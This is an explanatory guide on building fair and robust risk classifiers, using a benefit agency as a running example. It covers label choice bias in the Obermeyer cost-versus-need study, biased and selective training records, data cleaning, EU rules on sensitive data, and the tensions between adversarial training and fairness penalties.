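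Sometimes a classifier is the wrong remedy. If most faulty claims come from one confusing question on the form, rewriting the question would prevent those mistakes and spare claimants an investigation. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes two signs that a system needs deeper change than an algorithm can provide. One is that a trait such as ethnic origin influences nearly all the information available about people. The other is that earlier attempts to correct a bias failed because people changed their behaviour in response.

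An audit often starts too late to question the objective. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want auditors to record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation. They also want the burdens a system shifts to other people, such as delays, paperwork and appeals, to count as part of its performance. An outside auditor may have no mandate to question a policy, so it makes sense to ask these questions before the system is built, while the people who set the policy are still deciding. The comparison with no automation should include the errors of the current process, since staff who pick claims by hand also make mistakes.

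### What the model should predict

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, distinguish an algorithm's ideal target, which is what the decision-maker needs to know, from its actual target, which is the variable it predicts. The two differ because no dataset has a column called "future health needs". Developers use a stand-in, or proxy, and the proxy may fit some groups better than others. The playbook calls the result label choice bias, a label being the recorded answer that a model learns to predict. Its examples come from work with hospitals, insurers and government agencies:

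| Use | Ideal target | Actual target | Source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra care for the sickest | Health needs | Cost of care | Hospitals spend less on Black patients with the same needs |
| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient will probably use | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
| Clinic scheduling | Choosing not to attend | Any missed appointment | Some groups face more barriers to attending |
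| Preventive care | Onset of a disease | A diagnosis code sent to an insurer | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital and the insurance |
| Discharge from hospital | Ability to live at home without help | Physical mobility | Poor mobility affects people with low incomes more |

Lenders have the same problem when they use income to stand for creditworthiness, as do courts when they use arrests to stand for crime.

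The right target also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In triage, a quick first assessment takes few resources and a missed emergency can be fatal, so the playbook's team concentrated on misses. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to overlook, and the team matched these to diagnoses and test results in the records. By that standard, the hospital's existing triage method identified critical conditions much better in white patients than in Black patients.

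### The study of cost and need

The first row of the table comes from the 2019 study. Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders rarely get as much access as these researchers, who obtained the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, along with the patients' later medical records.

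Their sample came from one large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

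At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores. Yet the scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995.

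This is because hospitals spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on other patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers considered other causes, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust, and how doctors treat Black patients.

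To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They compared the white patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic illnesses. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

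That figure measures how unfair the selection was, but it overstates what a better target would achieve. The simulation used the illnesses that patients really had, while a working model has to predict them. In a second experiment, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models were identical except for their target:

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
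|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of programme places. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients, but almost as good at finding those with avoidable costs, which care management is mainly meant to prevent. It also captured 41% more of the chronic conditions. A hospital would therefore have lost little of the programme's intended benefit. Because the programme has a fixed size, some White patients would still have lost their places and been worse off.

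Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among people with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

### Why a wrong target passes later tests

A simple model shows how accurate predictions of cost become unfair predictions of need. Let H be a patient's need, C the cost of their care, and a the amount the health system spends per unit of need. Then C = a × H, so H = C / a. If the system spends 20% less on one group for the same need, members of that group are 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as ill as other people with the same predicted cost. The gap among the hospital's patients was about this size (4.8 / 3.8 ≈ 1.26).

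Each later test compares the predictions with recorded costs, which already reflect the lower spending. The model is accurate overall and calibrated for both groups. It also passes a robustness check, since small changes to a claim barely move the score, and monitoring, since costs still match the predictions a year later. Better cost data would only make the model reproduce the spending difference more exactly. Removing race from the inputs does not help either, and the algorithm in the study never used it.

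The test that works needs a second measure that is closer to the ideal target. Testers group people into bands by score, then compare the average of that measure between groups within each band. They should use several measures because each has gaps; even blood pressure is missing for patients who never see a doctor. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues warn that no automatic check can replace this step, because a person has to say what the ideal target is.

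### What the maker did next

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They measured this reduction in predictions on stored data, so it isn't evidence that hospitals received a new product or that more Black patients got help. They planned to put further improvements into a future version.

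Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the product as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". This was true but did not answer the complaint. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* also quotes an Optum spokesman as saying that such tools should never replace a doctor's knowledge of the patient, but the enrolment figures make that a weak safeguard here.

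### Labels from past decisions

Many datasets record what somebody decided about a person, which may be wrong. A hiring model may learn from managers' ratings, and a model for reading knee X-rays may learn from radiologists' grades. The playbook reports that radiologists miss causes of knee pain that affect underserved groups, so a model that copies their grades will miss the same causes.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 claimants each include 200 people with faulty claims. Past investigators caught all the faulty claims, but they also wrongly recorded 5% of sound claims as faulty in the first group and 15% in the second. The records then show 240 faulty claims in the first group and 320 in the second. A model that reproduces these labels perfectly will score 100% for accuracy and satisfy equalized odds when tested against them, but it will wrongly flag 40 people in the first group and 120 in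 the second.

The agency can look for this by giving a random sample of old cases to new investigators, who see neither the original decision nor the claimant's group. It should then compare how often the new and original decisions differ for each group. If the new investigators share the old ones' assumptions, they will repeat the errors, so the agency also needs some cases with firmer evidence, such as payroll records.

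### Records that exist only for some people

A benefit agency knows the outcome only for claims that someone investigated. Suppose it investigated 400 of 1,000 claims in one district and 100 of 1,000 in another, and that 20% of claims in both districts were faulty. If it picked the claims at random, it found about 80 faulty claims in the first district and 20 in the second. A developer who treats all the uninvestigated claims as sound will record base rates of about 8% and 2%. A model trained on this data will learn that the first district is four times as risky, when the only difference was the number of investigations.

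Training on investigated claims alone avoids that mistake, but it works properly only if investigators chose claims at random or recorded all their reasons for choosing them. Usually they picked claims that looked suspicious, and Amsterdam's training cases were selected this way.

One of the playbook's partners faced this problem when looking for patients with poorly controlled diabetes. The usual method trains on all patients and treats those without a blood sugar test as healthy, although some have high blood sugar and lack access to a doctor. The partner instead trained its model only on tested patients and applied it to everyone. It planned to send home test kits to the untested patients with the highest predicted risk. In early results, the model disproportionately identified patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods. The kits are essential because untested patients may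 differ from tested ones in ways the model's data don't capture. A benefit agency can get similar evidence by investigating a small random sample of claims, including some that look sound, though this subjects some claimants to needless investigations.

A dataset can also contain too few people from a group. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. This is the right target, but the devices perform poorly in Black patients, which Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues attribute to training on mainly white patients. Collecting more records from the underrepresented group can fix this kind of problem, but not a wrong target or biased labels.

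### Cleaning the data

Developers usually delete records that look wrong before training a model. This makes the model more robust, because a few corrupted records can distort what it learns. But cleaning rules flag records that differ from the majority, so they can delete accurate records of people in small groups whose circumstances are unusual.

Deleting outliers can remove a much larger share of one group's records than another's. Suppose a dataset has 9,500 claims from people with steady salaries and 500 from seasonal workers. Month-to-month swings in income follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, but the seasonal workers' average is 1.5 standard deviations higher. If a developer deletes every claim with an income swing more than 2.5 standard deviations above the salaried average, this removes 0.6% of the salaried claims and 16% of the seasonal ones. Seasonal workers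 then account for 57% of the deletions, although they supplied only 5% of the records. Deleting incomplete records can have a similar effect, since people who rarely see a doctor or an adviser leave more gaps in their files.

Keeping every record also has a drawback. Suppose 100 of the 500 seasonal claims are faulty, and a data-entry error has marked another 50 sound claims as faulty. The recorded base rate among seasonal workers rises from 20% to 30%. The same 50 errors among salaried workers would raise their rate from 20% to only 20.5%. A small group is therefore more affected both by bad records and by the rule that removes them.

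Now suppose that a filter for suspicious records catches 40 of the 50 errors but also flags 72 of the 450 correct records. These include 40 of the 100 truly faulty claims, because unusual claims are faulty more often. The agency has three options:

| | Keep all records | Delete flagged records | Check flagged records by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal records left | 500 | 388 | 500 |
| Recorded share of faulty claims (truth: 20%) | 30% | 18% | 22% |
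| Truly faulty claims left for training | 100 | 60 | 100 |

If the agency keeps all the records, the model will flag too many seasonal workers. If it deletes the records the filter flagged, the recorded share comes out about right, but the model loses 40% of its examples of faulty seasonal claims and may miss similar ones later. Cleaning the test data with the same filter would hide those misses. Checking by hand largely avoids the choice between robustness and fairness, but it means reading 112 files. An agency that can't check the whole dataset this way should start with the groups that lose the largest share of records.

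Corruption can also be deliberate, and an attacker may target one group. If that group makes up 5% of cases, a 10-point rise in its error rate adds only half a point to the overall rate, which routine checks may miss. The standard defences are to limit who can change the data, log every change, and compare each group's size and recorded outcomes before and after each update.

### Which group data testers may hold

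Testers can make these comparisons only if they know which group each person belongs to. Ferrara explains that a model that isn't given the protected trait can still treat groups differently, because other variables encode that trait. An organisation that chooses not to collect this data, perhaps to protect people, mainly prevents itself from seeing the difference.

Holding this data also creates risks, since records of people's ethnicity, health or religion can leak or be used for another purpose. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of such "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so the benefit agency can compare errors for men and women fairly easily, but it needs a specific legal ground to do so for ethnic groups or disabled people.

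The AI Act now provides a broader permission. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a new Article 4a that exceptionally allows organisations to process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the processing must be strictly necessary for that purpose. The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. They had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, keep the sensitive data from other parties, and delete it once they had corrected the bias. Those conditions remain a sensible minimum for anyone who uses the new rule. Article 4a permits testing but doesn't require it, and the Act's duty to look for bias is not yet in force.

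The extension is controversial. Mondaq reports that the EU's data protection authorities listed this use of sensitive data among their main concerns in January, before lawmakers settled the final text. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, argues that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards. EDF (2026), which represents disabled people, emphasises the harm biased AI can do to them, and measuring that harm requires data on disability.

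A sample-size calculation can show how much data is "strictly necessary". To estimate a false positive rate of about 20% to within 5 percentage points, testers need roughly 250 people with sound claims in each group. An agency with 100,000 claimants can therefore often use a sample instead of recording everyone's ethnicity. The sample has to be representative, which is difficult if people can decline to answer.

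Where group data is missing, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues suggest estimating race from surnames and addresses, which works better for comparing groups than for judging individuals. Errors in these estimates usually make gaps between groups look smaller. For example, two groups might have false positive rates of 30% and 20%, with a fifth of the people assigned to each group belonging to the other. If those mistakes are unrelated to the outcome, the measured rates will be 28% and 22%, which shrinks the gap from 10 points to 6. Inferring someone's ethnicity can also raise the same legal problem as asking for it.

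### What a reviewer should see

Before approving the data, a reviewer at the benefit agency should have:

- a statement of the decision the classifier will support, the alternatives the team considered and the error rates of the current process;
- the ideal and actual targets side by side, with a comparison by group against at least one other measure of the ideal target;
- an account of who produced the labels, and the results by group when other people judged a sample of cases again;
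- the number of people in each group at every step, from everyone the system will judge, through those with a known outcome, to those left after cleaning;
- the reason for each cleaning rule, and the results of checking a sample of the deleted records by hand;
- a log of who supplied and changed the data;
- the legal ground for holding any sensitive data, with limits on access and a date for deletion.

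A missing document is reason to send the work back, but a serious mismatch between the two targets is reason to stop it, even if the model already predicts well. The team can retrain on a closer target or collect new data. If neither is possible, the agency should not use the classifier.

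## Training and choosing a model

Once a reviewer has approved the target and the data, the team can train a model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, to minimize the loss, which measures how far the model's scores are from the recorded answers. An ordinary loss rewards only accuracy, so a team that also wants robustness or fairness has to change it. Changes made for one aim can undo progress on the other. Researchers have studied this mostly on pictures of animals and vehicles and less often on data about people, so a team has to judge which findings apply to its own model.

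### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most common way to make a model harder to fool. The developer alters each training example to make it as misleading as possible, then trains the model to get the altered example right. In symbols, the developer looks for the parameters θ that

minimise the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

Here x stands for a case's features, y for the recorded answer, f for the model with parameters θ, and L for the loss. The alteration is δ, and its largest allowed size is ε. The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation outside is the training.

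In projected gradient descent, a standard attack, the program finds the direction of change in each feature that would raise the loss and moves the feature a small step that way. If a feature has moved further than ε, the program pulls it back to the limit. After about ten steps, the developer uses the altered cases to update the model's parameters, then attacks the updated model again.

Suppose the benefit agency's model multiplies two features by 2 and −1, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the claim is faulty. A faulty claim with a sum of 0.5 gets a probability of 62%. A claimant who can change each feature by 0.2 can lower the sum by 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, to −0.1, which reduces the probability to 48%. With a decision threshold of 50%, the model then misses the claim. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, rises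 from 0.47 to 0.74. Training on the altered claim reduces that loss by raising the claim's score or making the model rely less on the features that the attack exploits.

### Fairness penalties

To make a model fairer during training, a developer can add a penalty for differences between groups:

total loss = L + λ × (sum over groups of |L_g − L|).

L is the average loss for everyone, L_g is the average loss for group g, and λ sets the weight of the fairness penalty. Suppose one model has losses of 0.3 and 0.5 for two groups of equal size. The average is 0.4, and each group is 0.1 away from it, so the penalty term is 0.2. Another model has losses of 0.42 and 0.44, which gives an average of 0.43 and a penalty term of 0.02. The first model has the lower total when λ = 0.1 (0.42 against 0.432), but the second does when λ = 1 (0.45 against 0.6).

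The penalty can also favour levelling down. A third model with a loss of 0.5 for both groups is worse for the first group and no better for the second, but with λ = 1 its total is 0.5, lower than the first model's 0.6. A developer who uses a penalty therefore has to compare each group's results before and after applying it, because a smaller gap doesn't show which group's results changed.

### How adversarial training widens gaps

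Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures with equal numbers in each of ten classes. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. These are the errors for the two hardest and two easiest classes:

| Class | Unaltered pictures, ordinary training | Unaltered pictures, adversarial training | Altered pictures, adversarial training |
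|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The ordinary model got every altered picture wrong, so adversarial training helped all four classes on these pictures, though it helped cars much more than cats. On unaltered pictures, it raised the error for cats by 23.5 percentage points and for cars by only 4.3.

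In Xu and colleagues' figures, the model misjudged cats six times as often as cars under ordinary training, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the class differences as negligible. Adversarial training more than tripled both error rates but left the ratio almost unchanged. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) had found that class gaps exist under ordinary training and that adversarial training widens them. Models with very different designs struggled with the same classes, so the cause probably lies in the images. Cats and dogs look alike, and a small alteration is enough to make a model mistake one for the other.

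Theory supports two reasons why robust training can widen the accuracy gap between classes. Xu and colleagues analysed two classes, one of which is more spread out and therefore harder to recognise. The best robust model moves its boundary towards the harder class, which increases that class's errors and reduces those of the easier one. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, gave both classes the same spread but made one rarer. Some features gave strong evidence about the class, while many others gave weak evidence that an attacker could reverse. A robust model has to ignore the weak features, so it has less evidence and relies more on the fact that one class is common. In their example, one class is about seven times as common as the other, and the best ordinary model misjudges fewer than 0.1% of cases in either. The best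 robust model does equally well on the common class but misjudges half of the rare one.

This second cause matters for the benefit agency because faulty claims are usually much rarer than sound ones. Giving both classes equal weight in training removes this cause in the model that Hu and colleagues studied. But they also found that rarity has a different effect when extreme values are common in the data, so the agency can't assume the same correction will work on its own records.

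*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that training against larger alterations made robustness vary more between classes in earlier experiments by Ma, Wang and Liu (*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*). A developer who picks a large ε to be cautious may therefore protect some groups much better than others.

### How far developers have closed these gaps

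Xu and colleagues' remedy starts from a model that has already had adversarial training. It measures each class's errors on pictures set aside for the purpose and gives more weight to classes that do much worse than average. It also trains the most vulnerable classes against larger alterations. For the worst class, the error fell from 82.7% to 69.5% on altered pictures and from 33.8% to 26.8% on unaltered ones, but the average error on unaltered pictures rose from 15.5% to 17.0%.

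Giving more weight to a class's vulnerability during training was not enough to make that class as robust as the others. When researchers did this for the class "deer", the model became harder to fool on deer but made more mistakes on unaltered pictures of them. Training against larger alterations reduced the vulnerability without that side effect, although it can lower average accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues did better with a method that recalculates the class weights for each small batch of pictures. It finds the weights under which the model currently performs worst, within a limit on how unequal they may be, then trains the model with them. After two further passes through the data, accuracy on the worst class under a strong attack rose from 24.4% to 36.9%, while average accuracy stayed at 52.5%. This closed almost half of the gap between the worst class and the average. But on CIFAR-100,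 which has 100 classes, accuracy on the worst class under attack was no higher than 3% with any method they tested.

### How fairness penalties weaken robustness

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) studied the reverse effect in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*. They split a model's error under attack into the ordinary error, which is the share of cases the model gets wrong without any alteration, and the boundary error, which is the share it gets right but an attacker could make it get wrong. The cases counted in the boundary error lie close to the decision boundary, the line between one answer and another, so a small alteration can move them across it.

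A fairness penalty tends to shift the classifier's decision boundary away from the group with more errors and towards the group with fewer. Cases in the second group are often packed closely together, so the shift leaves more cases close enough to the boundary for an attacker to change their classification with a small alteration.

The researchers tested this on more than 20,000 pictures of faces, with models that predicted a person's ethnicity or age band. As they raised λ, the gaps between groups shrank, ordinary errors increased and the average distance to the boundary fell sharply. Exact distances are hard to calculate for large neural networks, so they used the difference between the model's two highest class probabilities instead. In the ethnicity task, the models with a fairness penalty had boundary errors up to 9% larger than the ordinary model. Adversarial training increased the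 distance again, but it also caused many more ordinary errors.

Their remedy is a bounded loss. With the usual logarithmic loss, a badly misjudged case can have an enormous loss, so a few such cases can drag the boundary a long way. The "ramp" loss is

min(1, max(0, 1 − y × f(x))),

where y is 1 or −1 and f(x) is a score whose sign gives the model's answer. No case can have a loss above 1. Compare two wrong answers, one with y × f(x) = −0.5 and the other with −5. Their logarithmic losses are 0.97 and 5.01, so the second counts about five times as much. Their ramp losses are both 1. In the experiments, models trained with the ramp loss and a fairness penalty were harder to fool than those trained with the unbounded losses. The drawback is that the people whom the model misjudges most badly no longer have extra influence on it. If they mostly belong to one group, the team should check that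 the ramp loss hasn't made their results worse.

### A model with one number per claim

Tran and colleagues explain the conflict with a model simple enough to solve exactly. Applied to the benefit agency, the model gives each claim a single number. These numbers follow a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1 for sound claims, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 for faulty ones. Both kinds of claim are equally common, and the agency flags every claim above a threshold. An attacker can move any number by 0.2 in either direction. In this model, fairness means that faulty and sound claims have the same error rate.

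Each aim has its own best threshold:

- The fair threshold is the same number of standard deviations from both centres. It is −1 + 2 / (2 + 1) = −0.33, which is two-thirds of a standard deviation from each.
- The ordinary threshold, which makes the fewest errors without an attack, is where the two curves cross, at 0.24.
- The robust threshold, which makes the fewest errors under attack, is where they would cross if each curve moved 0.2 towards the other. That is at 0.39.

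| | Fair | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | −0.33 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Missed positives | 25% | 35% | 38% |
| False positives | 25% | 11% | 8% |
| Gap between these error rates | 0 points | 24 points | 30 points |
| Average error, no attack | 25.2% | 23.0% | 23.1% |
| Average error under attack | 30.3% | 27.0% | 26.8% |
| Missed positives under attack | 29% | 39% | 42% |

Fairness lowers the threshold and robustness raises it. The upward shift explains Xu and colleagues' result, since moving from the ordinary to the robust threshold increases errors on the harder class and reduces them on the easier one. Even a weak fairness penalty lowers the threshold substantially. It falls from 0.24 to 0.09 with λ = 0.1, to −0.07 with λ = 0.2, and to −0.33 with any λ of one-third or more.

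The effect on safety depends on which error is dangerous. If missed positives do the serious harm, as with tumours, choosing the threshold for fairness also improves safety, while choosing it for robustness worsens both. The robust threshold misses the most positives even under attack, because it lowers average error by avoiding false alarms. Compared with the ordinary threshold, it reduces average error under attack by only 0.2 points and misses three more positives in every 100. If false alarms do the serious harm, choosing the threshold for robustness also improves safety, while choosing it for fairness worsens both.

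### What the conflict depends on

The biggest assumption in this model is that the class is also the protected group. The model equalises errors between faulty and sound claims, whereas a fairness check normally compares groups of people, such as men and women. The experiments make the same assumption. In the face tests, the model predicts ethnicity or age, and the researchers compare errors across those categories.

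With separate groups, much of the conflict can disappear. Suppose men and women each submit half of the claims, 65% of the men's claims and 35% of the women's are faulty, and the two bell curves are the same for both sexes. Half of all claims are still faulty, so the three thresholds don't change. Equalized odds now holds between men and women at any threshold, including the robust one, so satisfying it doesn't reduce robustness.

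A conflict remains if the agency requires the same overall error rate for men and women, the fairness measure Tran and colleagues used. Men have more faulty claims, and the classifier makes more errors on faulty claims at the ordinary and robust thresholds. The gap between the sexes is 0.3 times the gap in the table, so it is zero at the fair threshold, 7 points at the ordinary one and 9 points at the robust one. The conflict therefore depends on both the fairness measure and the data. It can also return under equalized odds if the curves differ between men and women.

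The best threshold also depends on the form of the attack. In the model, an attacker pushes every case towards the wrong answer, including sound claims towards a flag. In practice, a claimant has a reason to avoid a flag but none to attract one. If attacks can only lower the scores of faulty claims, the best threshold under attack is 0.21, slightly below the ordinary threshold. Robustness then slightly favours a lower threshold, as fairness does. Before accepting that fairness makes a model less robust, a team should therefore work out who could alter a case, which features they could change and what they would gain.

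### The cost in accuracy

Making the one-number model fairer also makes it less accurate, but most of the loss comes from the later improvements in fairness. If the agency moves the threshold from 0.24 to 0, the gap between error rates falls from 24 points to 15 and the average error rises by only 0.4 points. Closing the remaining 15-point gap raises the average error by another 1.9 points. The first improvements reduce accuracy only slightly because small changes around a model's most accurate setting barely affect its accuracy.

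This helps explain why studies can seem to disagree. Rodolfa and colleagues called the trade-off between fairness and accuracy negligible in their four public policy problems. Tran and colleagues, working with face pictures, saw ordinary errors grow steadily as they strengthened the penalty. The policy result is better evidence for an agency choosing whom to help or investigate, because it concerns real groups of people and similar decisions. However, it covers only accuracy and precision, so it doesn't show whether the fairer models were also easier to fool.

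### Newer evidence on groups of people

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, November 2026) tests robustness together with fairness between men and women. It uses the Adult dataset, whose 45,222 usable records include each person's sex and whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 without seeing the person's sex. To test robustness, an attack could change each of six numeric fields by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

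Instead of using a fixed penalty for unfairness, a team can keep the squared difference between men's and women's average scores below a limit τ. With τ = 0.015, the average scores may differ by up to about 12 percentage points (√0.015 ≈ 0.12). After each pass through the data, the program raises the weight on fairness if the model exceeds the limit. A limit is easier to review than a penalty because it states the largest gap allowed, which people can discuss before training. But it applies to average scores, so the team still has to measure the gap in actual decisions.

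These results are for a small neural network. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on actual positives and its accuracy on actual negatives.

| Training | Balanced accuracy, no attack | Balanced accuracy under attack | Demographic parity difference, no attack | Demographic parity difference under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 points | 24.2 points |
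| Adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 points | 18.9 points |
| Adversarial, τ = 0.015 | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 points | 9.6 points |

Adversarial training almost stopped the attack from widening the gap between men and women, but it left the original gap unchanged. Adding the budget cut that gap by about half and lowered accuracy by 3 points. Under attack, the model with a budget was still 8 points more accurate than the ordinarily trained model. Both robustness and fairness improved compared with ordinary training, which readers of the two older studies would not expect.

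Much of the improvement in parity came from levelling down, though. Without an attack, the budget reduced the share of men predicted to have a high income by 6.4 points and raised the share of women by 1.8. Among people who had a high income, the share the model correctly identified (the true positive rate) fell by 11.2 points for men and rose by 6.2 for women, so an 8.7-point lead for men became an 8.7-point lead for women. If a model used to allocate medical treatment changed in the same way, it would miss about 11 more of every 100 men who needed treatment.

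The study has other limits. The attack could alter a person's age and a statistical weight from the original survey, which real applicants could not easily change to fool a lender. Rivas and Frank didn't test a parity budget without adversarial training, so their results don't show how much the budget itself raises or lowers robustness. They ran each setting only three times, on one old dataset.

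An attacker can also target fairness directly. Chai and Wang (2023), in *To be Robust and to be Fair*, attacked a portrait classifier with small alterations that widened the gap in true positive rate between younger and older people from 3 points to 86. Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, likewise warn that a model can look fair until someone changes its inputs by amounts too small to notice. Testing fairness only on unaltered cases would miss this vulnerability.

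Chai and Wang explain why one defence can help against attacks on both fairness and accuracy. An attack on fairness raises scores in the group that already gets more positive predictions and lowers them in the other. An attack on accuracy lowers the scores of true positives and raises those of true negatives. Both attacks therefore raise the scores of true negatives in the first group and lower those of true positives in the second. For the other cases, they prove that protection against one attack limits the damage from the other, though the limit is looser when the two groups' cases are less alike.

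Their theorem concerns how stable a gap is, while Tran and colleagues study what happens when a developer closes it, so they can both be right. The income data fit the theorem because adversarial training kept the gap steady without reducing it. The remaining danger is that one group may be easier to attack than others, which Buselli (2025), in *No Metric Is an Island*, calls robustness bias.

### Training for the worst-off group

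A developer can also train the model to do as well as possible for whichever group currently has the worst results, by minimizing the largest of the groups' average losses instead of the average for everyone. This avoids one fault of a fairness penalty, because harming the better-off group never lowers the loss. That group can still lose accuracy as a side effect of changes that help another group.

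The program gives each group a weight and keeps adjusting it. *FAST-CAD* (2025), a system for diagnosing strokes without physical contact, does this for 12 demographic groups. It multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η sets how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With two groups, equal starting weights, losses of 0.2 and 0.4 and η = 1, the weights become 45% and 55% after one round. After ten rounds with the same losses, the worse-off group would have 88% of the weight.

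This kind of training can make a model both fairer and more robust to a change in the mix of groups, which is one form of distribution shift. Suppose an ordinary model misjudges 10% of salaried workers and 30% of seasonal workers, while a model trained for the worst-off group misjudges 15% and 18%. If 5% of claimants are seasonal, the ordinary model has the lower average error, at 11% compared with about 15%. If a recession raises the seasonal share to 40%, the ordinary model's average error rises to 18% and the other model's to only about 16%. Whatever the mix, a model's average error can't exceed its error for the worst-off group.

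That guarantee doesn't cover changes within a group, such as a new kind of seasonal job, or deliberate attacks. Tran and colleagues found that methods that focus on the worst-off group also made models easier to fool. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) suggests this may happen because an underrepresented group gains influence over the model, which can make its members more open to attack. To protect against both problems, the developer can alter the training cases as an attacker would, then weight the groups by their losses on the altered cases. Zhang and colleagues did this with image classes.

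Small groups remain difficult, partly because a high weight on 500 seasonal claims also puts a high weight on any wrong labels among them. Zhang and colleagues note that, for large neural networks, this kind of training may not help the worst-off group on new cases unless there are strong limits on how closely the model fits the training data. The team should therefore compare each group's error on the training data with its error on cases the model hasn't seen. A large difference for the smallest group means that the model has memorised that group's records.

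### Comparing candidate models

By this stage, a team usually has many models, trained with different penalties, budgets and limits on alterations. It can first remove any model that another one matches or beats on every measure. For example, Rivas and Frank tested a logistic regression and a neural network under attack, both with a budget of τ = 0.025. The logistic regression had a balanced accuracy of 70.7% and a demographic parity difference of 15.4 points. The neural network had a balanced accuracy of 73.1%, a demographic parity difference of 14.8 points and a smaller gap in true positive rate. A team that cares only about these measures has no reason to keep the simpler logistic regression.

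The list of measures has to be complete before anyone rules out a model. The ordinary neural network does worse than the adversarially trained one on accuracy and parity under attack, but it is slightly more accurate on unaltered cases. It therefore remains a candidate if nobody has the means or motive to alter the inputs.

The team can then compare the remaining models to calculate how much of one aim it gives up for each further gain in another. The table below shows the neural network's results under attacks with different budgets. In the third column, a plus sign means the true positive rate is higher for men, and a minus sign means it is higher for women.

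| Parity budget τ | Balanced accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Gap in true positive rate | Accuracy lost per point of parity gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 18.9 points | +9.9 points | – |
| 0.025 | 73.1% | 14.8 points | +1.8 points | 0.28 points |
| 0.015 | 71.1% | 9.6 points | −9.8 points | 0.38 points |
| 0.005 | 67.0% | 2.9 points | −22.5 points | 0.62 points |

No row is best on every measure. The accuracy lost for each point of parity gained more than doubles from the first step to the last. The first step improves both fairness measures and lowers accuracy by about 1 point, which many teams would accept. Each later step improves parity but opens a wider gap in true positive rate, this time against men. A team should take those steps only if it has a reason to want equal selection rates even though the model will miss more qualified men. Rivas and Frank prove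 that demographic parity can be perfect while the gap in true positive rate takes any value, so a team can't use one as a stand-in for the other.

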